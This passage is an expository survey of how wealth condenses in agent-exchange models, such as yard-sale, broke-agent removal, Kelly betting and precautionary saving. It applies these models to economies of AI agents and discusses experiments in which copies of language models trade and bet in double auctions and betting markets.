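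Condensation also depends on what other trades take place. In *Kinetic Models of Wealth Distribution Having Extreme Inequality* (2023), Ghosh, Banerjee and colleagues simulated traders who sometimes followed the yard-sale rule and sometimes exchanged money at random. Condensation disappeared in large populations as long as the chance of a random exchange did not vanish. An agent economy that combines haggling with other kinds of payment may therefore avoid condensation, even if haggling alone would lead to it.

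### Removing broke agents

Wealth can also condense when the stakes are fixed. *Wealth Distributions in Models of Capital Exchange* (Ispolatov, Krapivsky and Redner, 1998) studies agents that meet at random and exchange one unit of wealth, with each side equally likely to win. An agent that reaches zero never trades again. Because a broke agent can't receive a unit, every remaining trade has an expected gain of zero for both sides, as the condensation theorem requires.

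A random walk shows how quickly agents disappear. Each trade moves an agent's balance up or down by one unit, and the agent is out as soon as its balance reaches zero. If every agent starts with one unit, the share that survives n trades is approximately

S ≈ √(2/(πn))

This is 8 per cent after 100 trades and 0.8 per cent after 10,000.

Trade also slows down, because more and more of the agents that a survivor might meet have already left. If a survivor makes two trades per unit of time at the start, its later rate is 2S. Substituting the formula for S gives

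dn/dt = 2√(2/(πn))

The solution is n^(3/2) = 3√(2/π) × t. Putting this back into the formula for S gives the share of agents still solvent at time t:

S(t) ≈ (2/(3πt))^(1/3)

In the 1998 paper, the share of agents still solvent falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of time. It is about 13 per cent at time 100 and 6 per cent at time 1,000. If a platform matched survivors only with one another, trade would not slow down as agents went broke, and the solvent share would fall in inverse proportion to the square root of time instead. Efficient matching would therefore concentrate money faster.

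Larger budgets delay the process considerably. An agent with ten times the budget can make about a hundred times as many trades before it faces the same risk of going broke. The sum of squares also gives the average number of trades until one agent has everything. If N agents start with b units each, the sum of their squared balances must rise from Nb² to N²b², and each trade adds two on average. The number of trades is therefore

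N(N − 1)b²/2

Ten agents with budgets of ten payments each need 4,500 trades on average. With budgets of 100 payments, they need 450,000.

Simulations support this account. Sanabria Montaña, Huerta-Quintanilla and Rodríguez-Achach (2009), in *Class formation in a social network with asset exchange*, gave 500 agents 100 units of money each and fixed the stake at 20 units. The money settled into an exponential distribution when broke agents could return to the game, and condensed when they could not. The time to condensation grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.9, close to the power of 2 in the formula. When the stake was instead 20 per cent of the poorer agent's wealth, the time grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

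A platform that measured inequality only among running agents would miss the condensation. It could report low and steady inequality while nearly all of its original agents had gone broke. The survivors' balances settle into a fixed shape with a Gini coefficient of about 0.29, much lower than in the one-coin game. Including the agents that have left raises the coefficient to approximately 1 − 0.71 × S(t), where S(t) is the fraction of agents still solvent. When 6 per cent are solvent, the coefficient is 0.96.

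### When the richer agent has better odds

The odds in these models have so far been even or in the poorer agent's favour. Among AI agents, the odds could easily favour the richer one if money buys more compute or a stronger AI model. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the stronger model got better prices.

Ispolatov and colleagues analysed the extreme case, in which the richer agent always wins and broke agents leave. The share of agents still solvent then falls in inverse proportion to the square root of time, even though trade slows down. *Universal power law and condensation of wealth or population* (Igoshin, Makarov and Morozov, 2026) covers milder advantages and keeps broke agents in the game. In its model, two agents exchange one unit at a time, and the odds depend on the gap between their balances. A broke agent can still receive money, and if it is due to pay, nothing happens.

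If the odds favour the richer agent and there is enough money, the balances of most agents follow a power law. The share of agents with m units is proportional to 1/m², so large fortunes are far more common than in the one-coin game. The exponent doesn't depend on the size of the advantage or on exactly how the advantage grows with the gap in wealth, provided it levels off quickly enough.

A finite population can hold only a limited amount of money in this form, and nearly all the money above that limit goes to one agent. In the main example, which has 300 agents and lets the richer of two trading agents win 75 per cent of the time, the limit is about 2.5 units per agent. When Igoshin and colleagues raised the average balance from 6 to 12 units, the richest agent took 99.6 per cent of the added money.

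The outlier's fortune stabilises when enough of the other agents are broke. In this example, the richest agent loses a unit in 25 per cent of its encounters. It gains a unit in 75 per cent of its encounters with solvent agents, but nothing from broke ones. Gains and losses balance when a third of the other agents are solvent, because 75 per cent of a third is 25 per cent. If more of them were solvent, the richest agent would keep gaining. Two such outliers cannot coexist for long, because whichever is richer tends to win when they meet.

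If the richer agent wins only 51 per cent of the time, the same 300 agents can hold much more wealth, on the order of 100 units each, before an outlier appears. The richer agent's advantage therefore matters most in economies where budgets are large compared with prices.

In this kind of condensation, unlike the yard-sale kind, the other agents keep trading, and the distribution of their balances is stationary. The evidence comes from an approximate theory and simulations that agree with it closely. Igoshin and colleagues also compared the model with city populations, treating residents as the money. In 36 of 53 countries, the largest city exceeded the median size that a power law predicts, compared with about half expected by chance. This fits the predicted pattern but is little evidence that trade between agents produces it.

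### Keep, refill or shut down

The designer of an agent economy has to decide whether to keep a broke agent in the market, refill its balance or shut it down. Keeping it in the market helps only if it can earn money without staking any first. It cannot do so in the yard-sale model because, as Chakraborti notes, nobody will trade with an agent that has nothing to stake.

*Wealth Distributions in Asset Exchange Models* (Krapivsky and Redner, 2010) analyzes refills when the stake is fixed. Whenever an agent loses its last unit, it gets a new one from outside the economy. Each refill adds to the total, and the average balance grows with the square root of time. Refills become less frequent because fewer agents are close to zero. The table compares the three policies for fair exchanges of one unit, counting every agent that ever took part.

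| What happens to a broke agent | Share of agents solvent | Gini coefficient | Total money |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays and can still receive payments | Settles | Settles near 0.5 if budgets are large | Constant |
| It gets one new unit | 100% | Settles near 0.41 | Keeps growing |
| It leaves for good | Falls towards zero | Approaches 1 | Constant |

Turnover slows under refilling, which the low Gini coefficient does not show. The gaps between balances keep growing in absolute terms while the stake stays at one unit, so a rich agent takes longer and longer to lose its lead.

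Refills have to reach the agents that need them. Villafañe, Giordano and Laguna (2025), in *Wealth Inequality in Agent-Based Economies*, simulated a yard-sale economy in which agents dropped out below a tiny minimum balance and new money arrived after every round. Distributing the new money in proportion to existing wealth did not change the agents' relative positions. When agents staked different fractions of their wealth at even odds, all the excluded agents returned only if the distribution substantially favoured the poor.

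Shutting down broke agents saves compute, but in a closed market with fair trades it eventually leaves one agent with all the money. The outcome changes if the owner replaces each broke agent with a new copy and a fresh budget. Because the copies are identical, this has the same effect on the distribution of money as refilling the broke agent's budget.

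## Agents that choose their trades and save

The agents described so far pay a coin or join a bet whenever the rules require it. People usually trade because each side wants what the other has, and they save some money for bad times. Letting agents make these choices eliminates the bets that drive condensation in the yard-sale model, but wealth can still condense.

### The economists' objection

The best-known criticism of econophysics, the use of physicists' methods in economics, came from four economists sympathetic to the field. In *Worrying trends in econophysics*, Gallegati, Keen and colleagues (2006) objected that exchange models treat money like the energy of a gas, which collisions transfer but never create. In an industrial economy production creates income, so a model with only exchange cannot realistically explain where income comes from. The four economists also complained that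 the field ignored existing economics and resisted rigorous statistics. McCauley (2006), in *Response to Worrying Trends in Econophysics*, accepted much of the critique but not all of the proposed remedy. Ormerod (2016), one of the four critics, still saw the neglect of economics and the weak statistics as obstacles a decade later, in *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"*.

In John Angle's original model, the winner of each encounter takes some of the loser's wealth. Thomas Lux, another of the four, calls this a "burglar economy" in *Emergent Statistical Wealth Distributions in Simple Monetary Exchange Models* and points out that even slightly risk-averse agents would stay out of it. He doubts that improving the poorer agent's odds would persuade them to take part.

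Leaving out production does not always change how concentrated wealth becomes. Heinsalu and Patriarca (2014), in *Kinetic models of immediate exchange*, show that if production makes every agent's wealth grow at the same percentage rate, dividing all balances by the total growth gives the original model. Each agent's share of the wealth, and so the Gini coefficient, is the same as it would be without production. This works only if the amounts traded grow along with wealth, so it doesn't cover the one-coin game with a constant price. It also fails when some agents produce much more than others.

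### Random tastes instead of random payments

*Statistical Equilibrium Wealth Distributions in an Exchange Economy with Stochastic Preferences* (Silver, Slud and Takamoto, 2002) answers the objection about voluntary trade more directly. It models agents that own two goods and divide their wealth between the goods according to taste. Tastes change at random every period, and the agents then trade at the price that balances supply and demand. Nobody is forced to trade, but each change in price makes some agents' holdings worth more and others' worth less.

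As Lux explains, these gains and losses are enough to produce a stable, unequal distribution of the same general type as in Angle's model. A very rich agent can't accumulate all the wealth because its own demand raises the price of a good when it buys, and that demand is gone when it sells.

Lux also let up to 40 per cent of the agents charge others a monopoly price. Inequality rose and the monopolists were richer on average, but the very large fortunes seen in real economies still did not appear.

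Chakrabarti and Chakrabarti (2009), in *Microeconomics of the ideal gas like market models*, went further and derived a random-exchange rule from rational choice. Two agents meet, and each has produced a different good. Both want some of each good, and both want to keep some money for later. Let λ be the share of its resources that each agent keeps as money. Let ε be the share of their spending that goes on the first agent's good, which varies at random from one meeting to the next. If the agents start with balances m₁ and m₂ and trade at the price that clears the market, the first agent ends up with

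λm₁ + ε(1 − λ)(m₁ + m₂)

and the second agent has the rest. Physicists had already been using this equation as a rule for random exchange with saving.

For example, suppose that both agents have $10, they keep half of their resources as money, and 80 per cent of their spending goes on the first agent's good. At the market price, the first agent's output is worth $16 and the second's is worth $4. Counting money and output together, the first agent has $26 and the second has $14. Each keeps half, so they end up with $13 and $7. The second agent has lost $3 to the first, although each made the best choice available to it.

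The more the agents keep, the more equal they are. With a mean balance of one, the variance of the balances is (1 − λ)/(1 + 2λ). The distribution is close to a standard curve called the gamma distribution, which gives these approximate Gini coefficients:

| Share kept as money | Variance of balances | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.11 |

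These replies show that voluntary trade can produce the same distributions as random exchange. They don't show that real trade works this way, because they only replace random payments with random tastes. Chakrabarti and Chakrabarti's model also assumes that the two agents in a meeting have the same tastes, and that an agent keeps the same share of its resources however poor it is.

Production also has a strangely small role. If an agent doubles its output, the price of its good halves, so the agent earns the same income. The critics' point that production is the source of income therefore still holds.

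In these models, an agent may have a low balance because it bought goods it wanted, as the agent that ended up with $7 did. Similarly, an AI agent with little money left may have spent it on compute and finished its task, so a high Gini coefficient for balances does not prove that the poorer agents did badly.

### Refusing a fair bet

*Ideal-gas like market models with savings* defends random exchange by arguing that trades can look random across a whole market even if every trader has a good reason for each trade. This argument may justify pairing agents at random, but it doesn't explain why an agent would accept a trade that is likely to make it poorer.

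In Heinsalu and Patriarca's model, agents can refuse trades. Two agents each offer a random part of their wealth, and an agent is more likely to refuse the swap the more it would lose. The final distribution, with a Gini coefficient of 0.375, was the same as without refusals, although it took longer to reach. When the rule instead blocked some of the trades that would have benefited the poorer agent, more agents ended up poor. Symmetric refusals have little effect because the agents still accept some losses. One agent's gain is always the other's loss in this model, so trade would stop if no agent accepted a loss.

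An agent that wants its money to grow as fast as possible in the long run is stricter. The standard formula comes from John Kelly, and *Cooperation Evolution in Random Multiplicative Environments* (2008) applies it to repeated gambles. If an agent stakes a fraction f of its wealth at even payouts and wins with probability p, its typical growth per bet is

g = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

For a fair bet, p is one half and the formula becomes ½ ln(1 − f²). This is negative for every stake above zero, so the best stake is zero. Even the richer agent in a yard-sale bet, which risks a smaller fraction of its wealth, should refuse. If all agents followed this rule, none would make the bets that drive condensation in the yard-sale model.

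If the chance of winning is 55 per cent, an agent's wealth grows fastest when it stakes 10 per cent of it, and growth falls back to zero at a stake of about 20 per cent. Moukarzel found that condensation stops at that same stake and those same odds. A poorer agent that insisted on positive growth would therefore accept only bets with odds good enough to prevent condensation. Its richer partner would then have the worse odds and refuse, so two such agents would never bet against each other for money alone.

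Agents would still trade if the trade created enough value to justify the risk. For example, an agent with $100 might buy a service from a richer agent when mistakes in the price are equally likely to cost it $20 or save it $20. Like a fair bet of 20 per cent of its wealth, this risk typically costs the buyer about 2 per cent of its wealth, so the purchase is worthwhile if it also leaves the buyer about $2 better off on average. If the seller gains the same amount, its wealth grows by a smaller percentage, so repeated trades tend to narrow the relative gap between them.

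All this depends on the agent's goal. An agent that maximises only its expected profit is indifferent to a fair bet and would stake its whole balance on a bet with slightly favourable odds, so it can go broke very quickly.

Neñer and Laguna (2020), in *Optimal risk in wealth exchange models*, simulated 10,000 yard-sale agents that each staked their own fixed fraction of their wealth. With fair bets, the richest agent after 50,000 rounds tended to be one with a high stake. This is consistent with the proof by Börgers and Greengard that an agent's stake doesn't affect its chance of ending up with everything, because the proof concerns the final outcome and the simulations stopped long before that. By then, agents with high stakes had had time to win or lose a great deal, while the wealth of those with the lowest stakes had barely changed. A platform that copied its richest agent at that point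 would probably be copying one that takes large risks.

The best strategy changes when the poorer agent has better odds. *Limiting risk to reduce inequality* (2025) found that when the poorer agent could have up to a 60 per cent chance of winning, agents did best on average with a stake of about 27 per cent. Agents lost everything if their stake exceeded a higher critical level.

### Saving when nobody can borrow

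Economists usually start from a different kind of bad luck, uncertain income. Truman Bewley, Mark Huggett and S. Rao Aiyagari developed the standard model. Its households have the same preferences and earning prospects, but luck makes some earn more than others in any given year. They can save at a common interest rate, but they can't insure their income, and in the strictest version they can't borrow at all to get through a bad period.

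The households respond with precautionary saving, which means holding extra money because future income is uncertain. In a simplified two-period example, an agent has some money now and will receive either 6 or 14 units next period, with equal chances. It earns no interest and cares equally about both periods. Each extra unit of spending is worth less to it than the one before, so the value of spending in the table is its logarithm.

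| Money now | Saved if next income is certain to be 10 | Saved if next income is 6 or 14 | Precautionary saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 5 | 5.52 | 0.52 |
| 40 | 15 | 15.32 | 0.32 |

With 10 units, the agent would save nothing if its income were certain. Uncertainty makes it save 0.74 units, because an extra unit would help more in a bad period than in a good one. With 5 units, the agent would like to borrow but can't, so it spends everything. With 40 units, it already has plenty for a bad period and needs little extra protection.

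The same thing happens when the periods continue indefinitely. Agents build up a reserve in good times and use it in bad times. Once the reserve is large, a slightly impatient agent stops adding to it because the interest is too low. Rich agents therefore tend to spend down their wealth, while poor agents try to build theirs up. Wealth does not condense but settles into a stationary distribution, within which individual agents keep moving up and down.

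Standard versions of this model have wealth Gini coefficients of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. Greenberg and Gao list much higher figures for real countries, with 0.67 in Germany, 0.70 in the United Kingdom and 0.80 in the United States. In the model, many households build modest reserves but hardly any build great fortunes, because a rich household has little reason to save more for protection.

The effect on total saving is also modest. Aiyagari (1993), in *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving*, estimated that precautionary saving adds less than 3 percentage points to the economy's saving rate. Cozzi (2011), in *Precautionary Savings and Wealth Inequality*, varied the model's assumptions widely and still found only a modest effect on saving. Changing the borrowing limit, however, had a relatively large effect on wealth inequality. The exact terms of credit are therefore an important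 design choice in an agent economy, even if most agents rarely borrow.

### When luck compounds

Identical agents can become far more unequal if luck affects the return on their wealth instead of their income. *Instability and Concentration in the Distribution of Wealth* (Fernholz and Fernholz, 2014) studies households with the same patience and abilities that each make their own risky investments. In its model, without taxes, limits on inheritance or other redistribution, wealth eventually concentrates entirely at the top.

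This happens even if the households never trade with one another. A lucky year increases a household's wealth, and the next year's return applies to the larger amount. If returns vary independently by about 5 percentage points a year and all households start equal, the Gini coefficient in a large population is roughly 0.28 after 100 years, 0.52 after 400 and 0.84 after 1,600, and it keeps rising towards 1.

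In the precautionary saving model, by contrast, a lucky year adds a limited amount to a household's wealth, and the household gradually spends it. In Fernholz and Fernholz's model, households' wealth does not return towards the average in this way. *A Model of Economic Mobility and the Distribution of Wealth* (Fernholz, 2016) finds that inequality in a related model depends only on how much separate investment risk households take and how strongly their wealth returns towards the average. In that model, the rich also stay rich for longer when inequality is higher.

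Agents that refuse fair bets still face this process, because a purposeful agent should accept favourable ones. Suppose many identical agents each make separate bets with outsiders, staking the ideal 10 per cent of their wealth on a 55 per cent chance of winning in every round. After 400 rounds, the typical agent has about seven times what it started with, but the Gini coefficient is about 0.84 and roughly one agent in six has less than it started with.

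Inequality levels off only if some mechanism keeps narrowing the gaps in wealth. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models 2,000 human households over 600 periods in an economy where machines gradually take over most work. Wage earners keep buying shares, and new households with little wealth replace a few existing ones each period. These two flows prevent condensation, and the final level of inequality depends mainly on how much returns differ between households.

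| Spread of returns (standard deviation) | Gini coefficient | Share of the richest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.44 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 24% |
| 0.07 | 0.75 | 39% |

This is not a strict test of identical agents, because the households start out unequal, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.6, and some earn better returns than others for several periods in a row. About half of an advantage in returns remains after eight periods. The results show how sensitive wealth is to small differences in returns, but not how much inequality luck alone would have caused.

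### Merging budgets

AI agents that work for the same owner can pool all their money, which households usually can't do with strangers. If four agents have balances of 0, 0, 1 and 3 and each needs to pay one unit, only two can pay from their own balances, but all four can pay from a shared budget of four units. No agent is broke while the pool has money, and there are no separate balances to become unequal.

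Pooling also reduces the growth that agents lose to risk. If ten agents make separate bets of the same size, their wins and losses partly cancel out, and the variance of their average return is a tenth of one agent's. Suppose ten agents pool the proceeds of the favourable bets above and divide the money equally before each round. Their typical growth rises from about 0.5 to 0.95 per cent per round. After 400 rounds they have about 44 times their starting money, compared with seven times for a typical agent on its own. *Cooperation Evolution in Random Multiplicative Environments* recommends combining sharing with cautious stakes, since an agent often doesn't know the true odds and may bet too much.

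The benefit of pooling budgets depends on the agents' luck being independent. If copies of one model all make the same mistake, the pool loses as large a share of its money as a single agent would. A shared budget also lets one faulty agent spend money the others need, which separate hard limits would prevent.

Insurance is harder to arrange between agents with different owners. They could agree in advance that lucky agents will pay unlucky ones, but each owner would need a way to check that the others' losses were real and that their agents had made a proper effort. Merging budgets under one owner avoids this problem because nobody gains by cheating. However, it doesn't reduce inequality between owners, and a large pool can grow faster than a small one because it spreads its risks more widely.

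### Language models in a double auction

The theory of purposeful trade assumes that agents take profitable opportunities. Struski, Swistak and colleagues tested this in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) by repeating the economist Vernon Smith's 1962 experiment with language models in place of people. Like many stock exchanges, the market was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post prices and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer.

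Struski and colleagues ran ten markets with each of three models and told the agents to maximise profit. Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers and lasted five rounds. Each agent knew only its own limit, the most it could pay or the least it could accept, and the limits ran from $0.75 to $3.25 on both sides. The program gave randomly chosen agents up to 300 turns per round. Theory predicts six trades per round at a price of $2.00, which would create $7.50 of total profit. In the table, efficiency is the share of the possible profit that the agents obtained, and price spread measures how far prices differed from $2.00, as a percentage of that price.

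| Traders | Trades in round 5 | Price spread in round 5 | Efficiency in round 1 | Efficiency in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 15.6% | 47% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 11.7% | 79% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 28.1% | 83% | 72% |
| People, 1962 | 6 | 3.5% | – | – |

The human traders' prices moved steadily towards $2.00. Among the models, only GPT-5.4 mini followed a similar pattern, but its prices in the last round were still about three times as spread out as the human traders' prices. The larger models did worse, although the experiment was not designed to test the effect of size.

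Most of the lost profit came from haggling for too long. The agents usually improved on the best available price one cent at a time, and GPT-5.4 mostly waited until the gap between buyers and sellers had almost closed. Many rounds ended before profitable trades could happen. In its worst round, GPT-5.4 obtained only 36 per cent of the possible $7.50 profit. More turns might have led to more trades, but an agent that was good at maximising profit would have taken the time limit into account.

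Some opening prices were also hard to explain as good strategy. When the other side of the market had already posted a price, GPT-5.4 agents nearly always opened at their own limit, offering to trade at no profit. They could have asked for a better price first and changed it later.

Copies of the same model also behaved differently when buying and when selling. Among GPT-5.4 mini agents, more than 90 per cent of the sellers' price improvements were one cent, while nearly 40 per cent of the buyers' were more than 25 cents. The two sides had mirror-image limits, so neither had a built-in advantage, but prices favoured the sellers. The average price fell from $2.33 to $2.13 but stayed above $2.00 in every round.

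The experiment could not show whether such differences build up into unequal wealth, because the agents did not carry a balance from one round to the next. If balances carried over, an agent that always sold might become richer than an identical copy that always bought. That gap would come from the model's habits in each role rather than from luck, so more rounds of trading would not average it out.

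## Copies of one model in a betting market

*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (Qian, 2026) comes closest so far to directly testing whether identical AI agents stay equally wealthy. Its agents kept their balances from one round to the next, unlike the traders in the double auctions.

Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 bet on a hidden three-bit state, which had eight possible values. Each agent got a private signal, such as the value of one of the bits, and then divided its whole balance among the eight states. Agents that had bet on the true state split the entire pool in proportion to their bets on it, as in pari-mutuel betting. An agent whose balance fell to zero could not borrow. Each market had five runs of 40 rounds.

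### Why equal information should mean equal wealth

Let wᵢ be agent i's share of the money, and let bᵢ(s) be the fraction of its balance that it puts on state s. If s turns out to be the true state, the agent's new share is

wᵢ × bᵢ(s) / M(s)

Here M(s) is the fraction of all the money in the market that was bet on s. The agent's growth in that round, measured as a logarithm, is therefore ln bᵢ(s) − ln M(s). The market term M(s) is the same for everyone, so it cancels when one agent's growth is subtracted from another's:

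growth of agent 1 − growth of agent 2 = ln b₁(s) − ln b₂(s)

Now suppose that agents bet in line with their beliefs, so that an agent puts 25 per cent of its money on a state it considers 25 per cent likely. This is what the Kelly rule recommends in such a market. The average of ln bᵢ(s) is then Iᵢ − H, where H is the uncertainty about the state before any signal arrives and Iᵢ is the amount of information in agent i's signal. H cancels as well, which leaves

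G₁ − G₂ = I₁ − I₂

where G is an agent's average growth per round. An agent that knows one bit has four possible states left and puts a quarter of its money on each. An agent that knows two bits has two states left and puts half on each. The better-informed agent always has twice as large a fraction of its money on the true state, so its wealth relative to the other agent's doubles every round. If they started equal, it is ahead by 1,024 to 1 after ten rounds.

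Two copies with the same signal should stay exactly equal in wealth, because they place the same bets and win or lose the same fraction of their money every round.

The growth law is part of an older body of theory about markets of Kelly bettors. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) proved that such bettors' wealth shifts according to Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. An agent's share of the money therefore behaves like the probability that its beliefs are right. They simulated 100 agents with different fixed beliefs about how often an event happens. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the richest agents were those that believed the frequency was about two thirds. The true frequency was one half, so chance had enriched agents with wrong beliefs over this short run.

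Before any live betting, Qian checked the growth law on probabilities that the agents stated. Across all pairs of agents, the difference in growth matched the difference in information to within 0.046 nats, inside the preregistered limit of 0.05 (one bit is 0.693 nats). This is weaker support than it looks, because both quantities came from the same stated probabilities. The match mainly shows that those probabilities were accurate, not that the agents would handle money well. But two copies that were told the same bit both stated the correct probabilities, which rules out errors in those probabilities as an explanation for what followed.

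### The copies drift apart

For the live market, Qian predicted that two copies with the same signal would end with balances within 10 per cent of each other in at least four of the five runs. The relative gap in the table is the difference between the two balances divided by their average.

| Run | Final shares of the two copies | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% and 25% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 37.5% and 62.5% | 0.5 |
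| 3 | 50% and 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 50% and 50% | 0 |
| 5 | Could not be scored | – |

Only two runs met the standard, so the test of equality failed.

Qian attributes the concentration of wealth to random sampling combined with the fact that agents that go broke can't recover. A language model picks each piece of text at random from a set of likely candidates, so two copies with the same prompt can give different answers. Suppose two copies have $100 each and both know one bit, which leaves four possible states. Copy A puts all $100 on one state. Copy B puts $25 on each of the four and can't go broke, because one of them must be true. If A's state comes up, A gets $160 of the $200 pool and B gets $40. Another state comes up three times in four, and then B takes everything. A has nothing left to bet with, like the agents that leave the market in the models of removal.

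A copy that makes a slip of this kind in only 1 per cent of rounds has a 26 per cent chance of going broke within 40 rounds, and a more than 99.9 per cent chance within 1,000.

But the final balances show that neither copy went broke in the two unequal runs. If either had, the relative gap would have been 2.0; in the first run, the poorer copy still had a quarter of the money. An agent that routinely bet everything on one of four states would have almost no chance of lasting ten rounds, let alone 40.

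The fifth run fits Qian's explanation better. It could not be scored because in one round nobody had bet on the true state, so there was no winner to pay. That can't happen if copies spread their bets over every state that their signal allows, so at least some bets must have left out states they should have covered.

A wealth gap can persist even if no agent goes broke. Under the growth formula, the ratio between two balances changes only when the agents put different fractions of their money on the true state. If two copies start with equal balances and one puts three times as large a fraction on the true state in a single round, they end that round with 75 and 25 per cent of their combined money. If they bet identically from then on, the split never changes. Unlike the one-coin game, this market has nothing that pulls rich agents back towards the average.

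If the copies keep differing at random, the gap between their balances tends to grow. Suppose that in each round one of two copies, chosen at random, gains 10 per cent relative to the other. After 100 rounds, a typical ratio between their balances is about 2.6 to 1. After 10,000 rounds, it is nearly 14,000 to 1, so one copy has almost all the money. The lead can still change hands, though at longer and longer intervals, unless one copy's balance reaches zero.

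### Limiting the damage from one bad bet

Making copies behave identically is hard. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Runs with identical settings often diverged within the first few per cent of the text, and these small differences led to different approaches. The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, depending on the setup. Lowering a model's temperature setting usually makes its output less random, but the variation persisted even at zero. Claude Opus 4.8 does not accept a temperature setting.

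Smaller stakes are a more promising remedy. If both copies in the $100 example bet only half their money, A's bad bet typically leaves it with $50 and B with $150. The gap is still large, but A can keep betting. In a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, agents that staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount had much more even wealth after 150 rounds than the theory predicts for full Kelly bettors. Qian's market required agents to bet their whole balance every round and had no minimum balance, so neither remedy has been tried on these copies.

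Language models don't reliably bet cautiously when given the choice. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had leading models of early 2026 bet on a simulated season of English football, with the goal of maximising long-run growth. Every model lost money on average over five runs, and several went broke in at least one. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8 per cent on average. The bookmakers' margin of about 5 per cent made it hard to profit but did not force any model to go broke. Agents had to bet on each of the 120 matchdays, but a penny was enough, so an agent that doubted its forecasts could have finished the season with nearly all its money.

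### When one copy knows more

Qian also ran a market in which agents running the same model received signals of unequal quality. The best-informed agent ended with at least 99.9 per cent of the money in all five runs. In four runs, the agents' final ranking by wealth matched their ranking by signal quality. In the fifth, two agents with noisy signals tied at zero.

The growth law explains why 40 rounds were enough. For example, a one-bit signal that is always correct carries 0.693 nats of information, and one that is wrong 10 per cent of the time carries 0.368. The difference of 0.325 nats makes the better-informed agent's wealth grow by about 38 per cent per round relative to the other's, which compounds to more than 400,000 to 1 over 40 rounds.

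Wealth condenses here as in the yard-sale model, but the agent with the best signal nearly always ends up with everything, whereas agents that start equal in the yard-sale model all have the same chance. An owner who gives its copies better data than a rival's copies get could therefore quickly take over a closed market of this kind, even if both use the same model and start with the same budget. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that the market's forecast is the average of the agents' beliefs weighted by their wealth, so an agent with nearly all the money sets the odds almost alone.

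The result depends on the closed pool, in which one agent can gain only what others lose. If two copies that both know the true state bet against outsiders at fixed odds, both copies' balances can grow at the maximum rate. Qian originally claimed that the information available about the world limited the agents' combined growth, but withdrew the claim after a reviewer pointed out this counterexample. Better information can still make agents unequal in wealth when they bet against outsiders, but the better-informed agent's profits don't come out of the other agents' balances.

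Qian ran each market five times with a handful of agents from one model family, which is enough to show that copies can become unequal but not how often they do. In a first attempt, the program could read only 36 per cent of the bets and replaced the rest with even bets across all the states, which by itself shaped the final balances. Qian corrected the fault and ran the markets again. All the experiments, including the ones on clustering below, cost about $139 in total, so repeating them with more runs would be cheap. Qian calls for independent replication with another company's models.

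### Copies that cluster

Most exchange models assume that chance affects each trade separately. In a further experiment, Qian had 20 agents repeatedly choose among 16 numbered positions. One position paid the highest market reward, and another paid a bonus for following a target set by the designer. Qian ran nine combinations of these payments eight times each and expected the agents to spread out around a point between those two positions.

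The agents clustered. An even spread over the 16 positions would have a variance of 21.25, but the highest variance in any of the 72 runs was 4.85. The median was zero, so in at least half the runs all the agents chose the same position. In three of the nine combinations, every agent chose the designer's target in all eight runs. In another, under identical conditions, seven runs ended near the highest market reward and one near the target. Randomness affected which position the group chose much more than whether it stayed together.

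The rules paid agents extra for choosing the same position as others, so this experiment alone does not prove that copies naturally cluster. In an earlier version with a much smaller model, the agents stayed spread almost evenly across positions, apparently because they could not work out which ones paid best.

Games that reward being different are a better test. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a city or a colour. The table shows how often two people, or two copies of the same model, gave the same answer.

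| Reward | Two people | Two copies of a model |
|---|---|---|
| None for matching or differing | 14% | 58% |
| For giving the same answer | 31% | 72% |
| For giving different answers | 4% | 27% |

The models understood the task, since they often wrote that they should choose something obscure, but copies tended to pick the same obscure thing. Telling them that the other player was an identical copy made little difference. They did better when told to write a long list of answers and then choose one at random. Results varied widely among the models, which date from 2025 or earlier. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed only 11 per cent of the time when rewarded for differing.

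Clustering can also cost agents money. In the minority game, players simultaneously choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side gain a point while the others lose one. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) found that 11 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro lost an average of 0.40 points each per round. Eleven agents flipping coins would lose about 0.25, and 11 copies of the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 0.26. The result for the larger model is suggestive at best because it comes from a pilot with only two runs.

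*AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a 2026 survey, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. Even without imitating one another, copies can end up on the same side of a trade if they receive similar information and reason about it in the same way.

### What shared luck does to inequality

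Correlated choices have opposite effects on the gaps between copies and on the risk to the whole group. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard formula for the part of this risk that remains in a large group. If N agents' results each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average result is

σ² × ((1 − ρ)/N + ρ)

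Only the first term shrinks as the group grows. The variance of the difference between two agents' results is 2σ²(1 − ρ), so it falls as the correlation ρ rises. The table applies both formulas to 100 agents trading with outsiders, where each agent's profit has a standard deviation of $10.

| Correlation between agents | Typical swing in the group's average | Typical swing in the gap between two agents |
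|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $14.14 |
| 0.16, as among the copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro | $4.10 | $12.96 |
| 0.5 | $7.11 | $10.00 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $0 |

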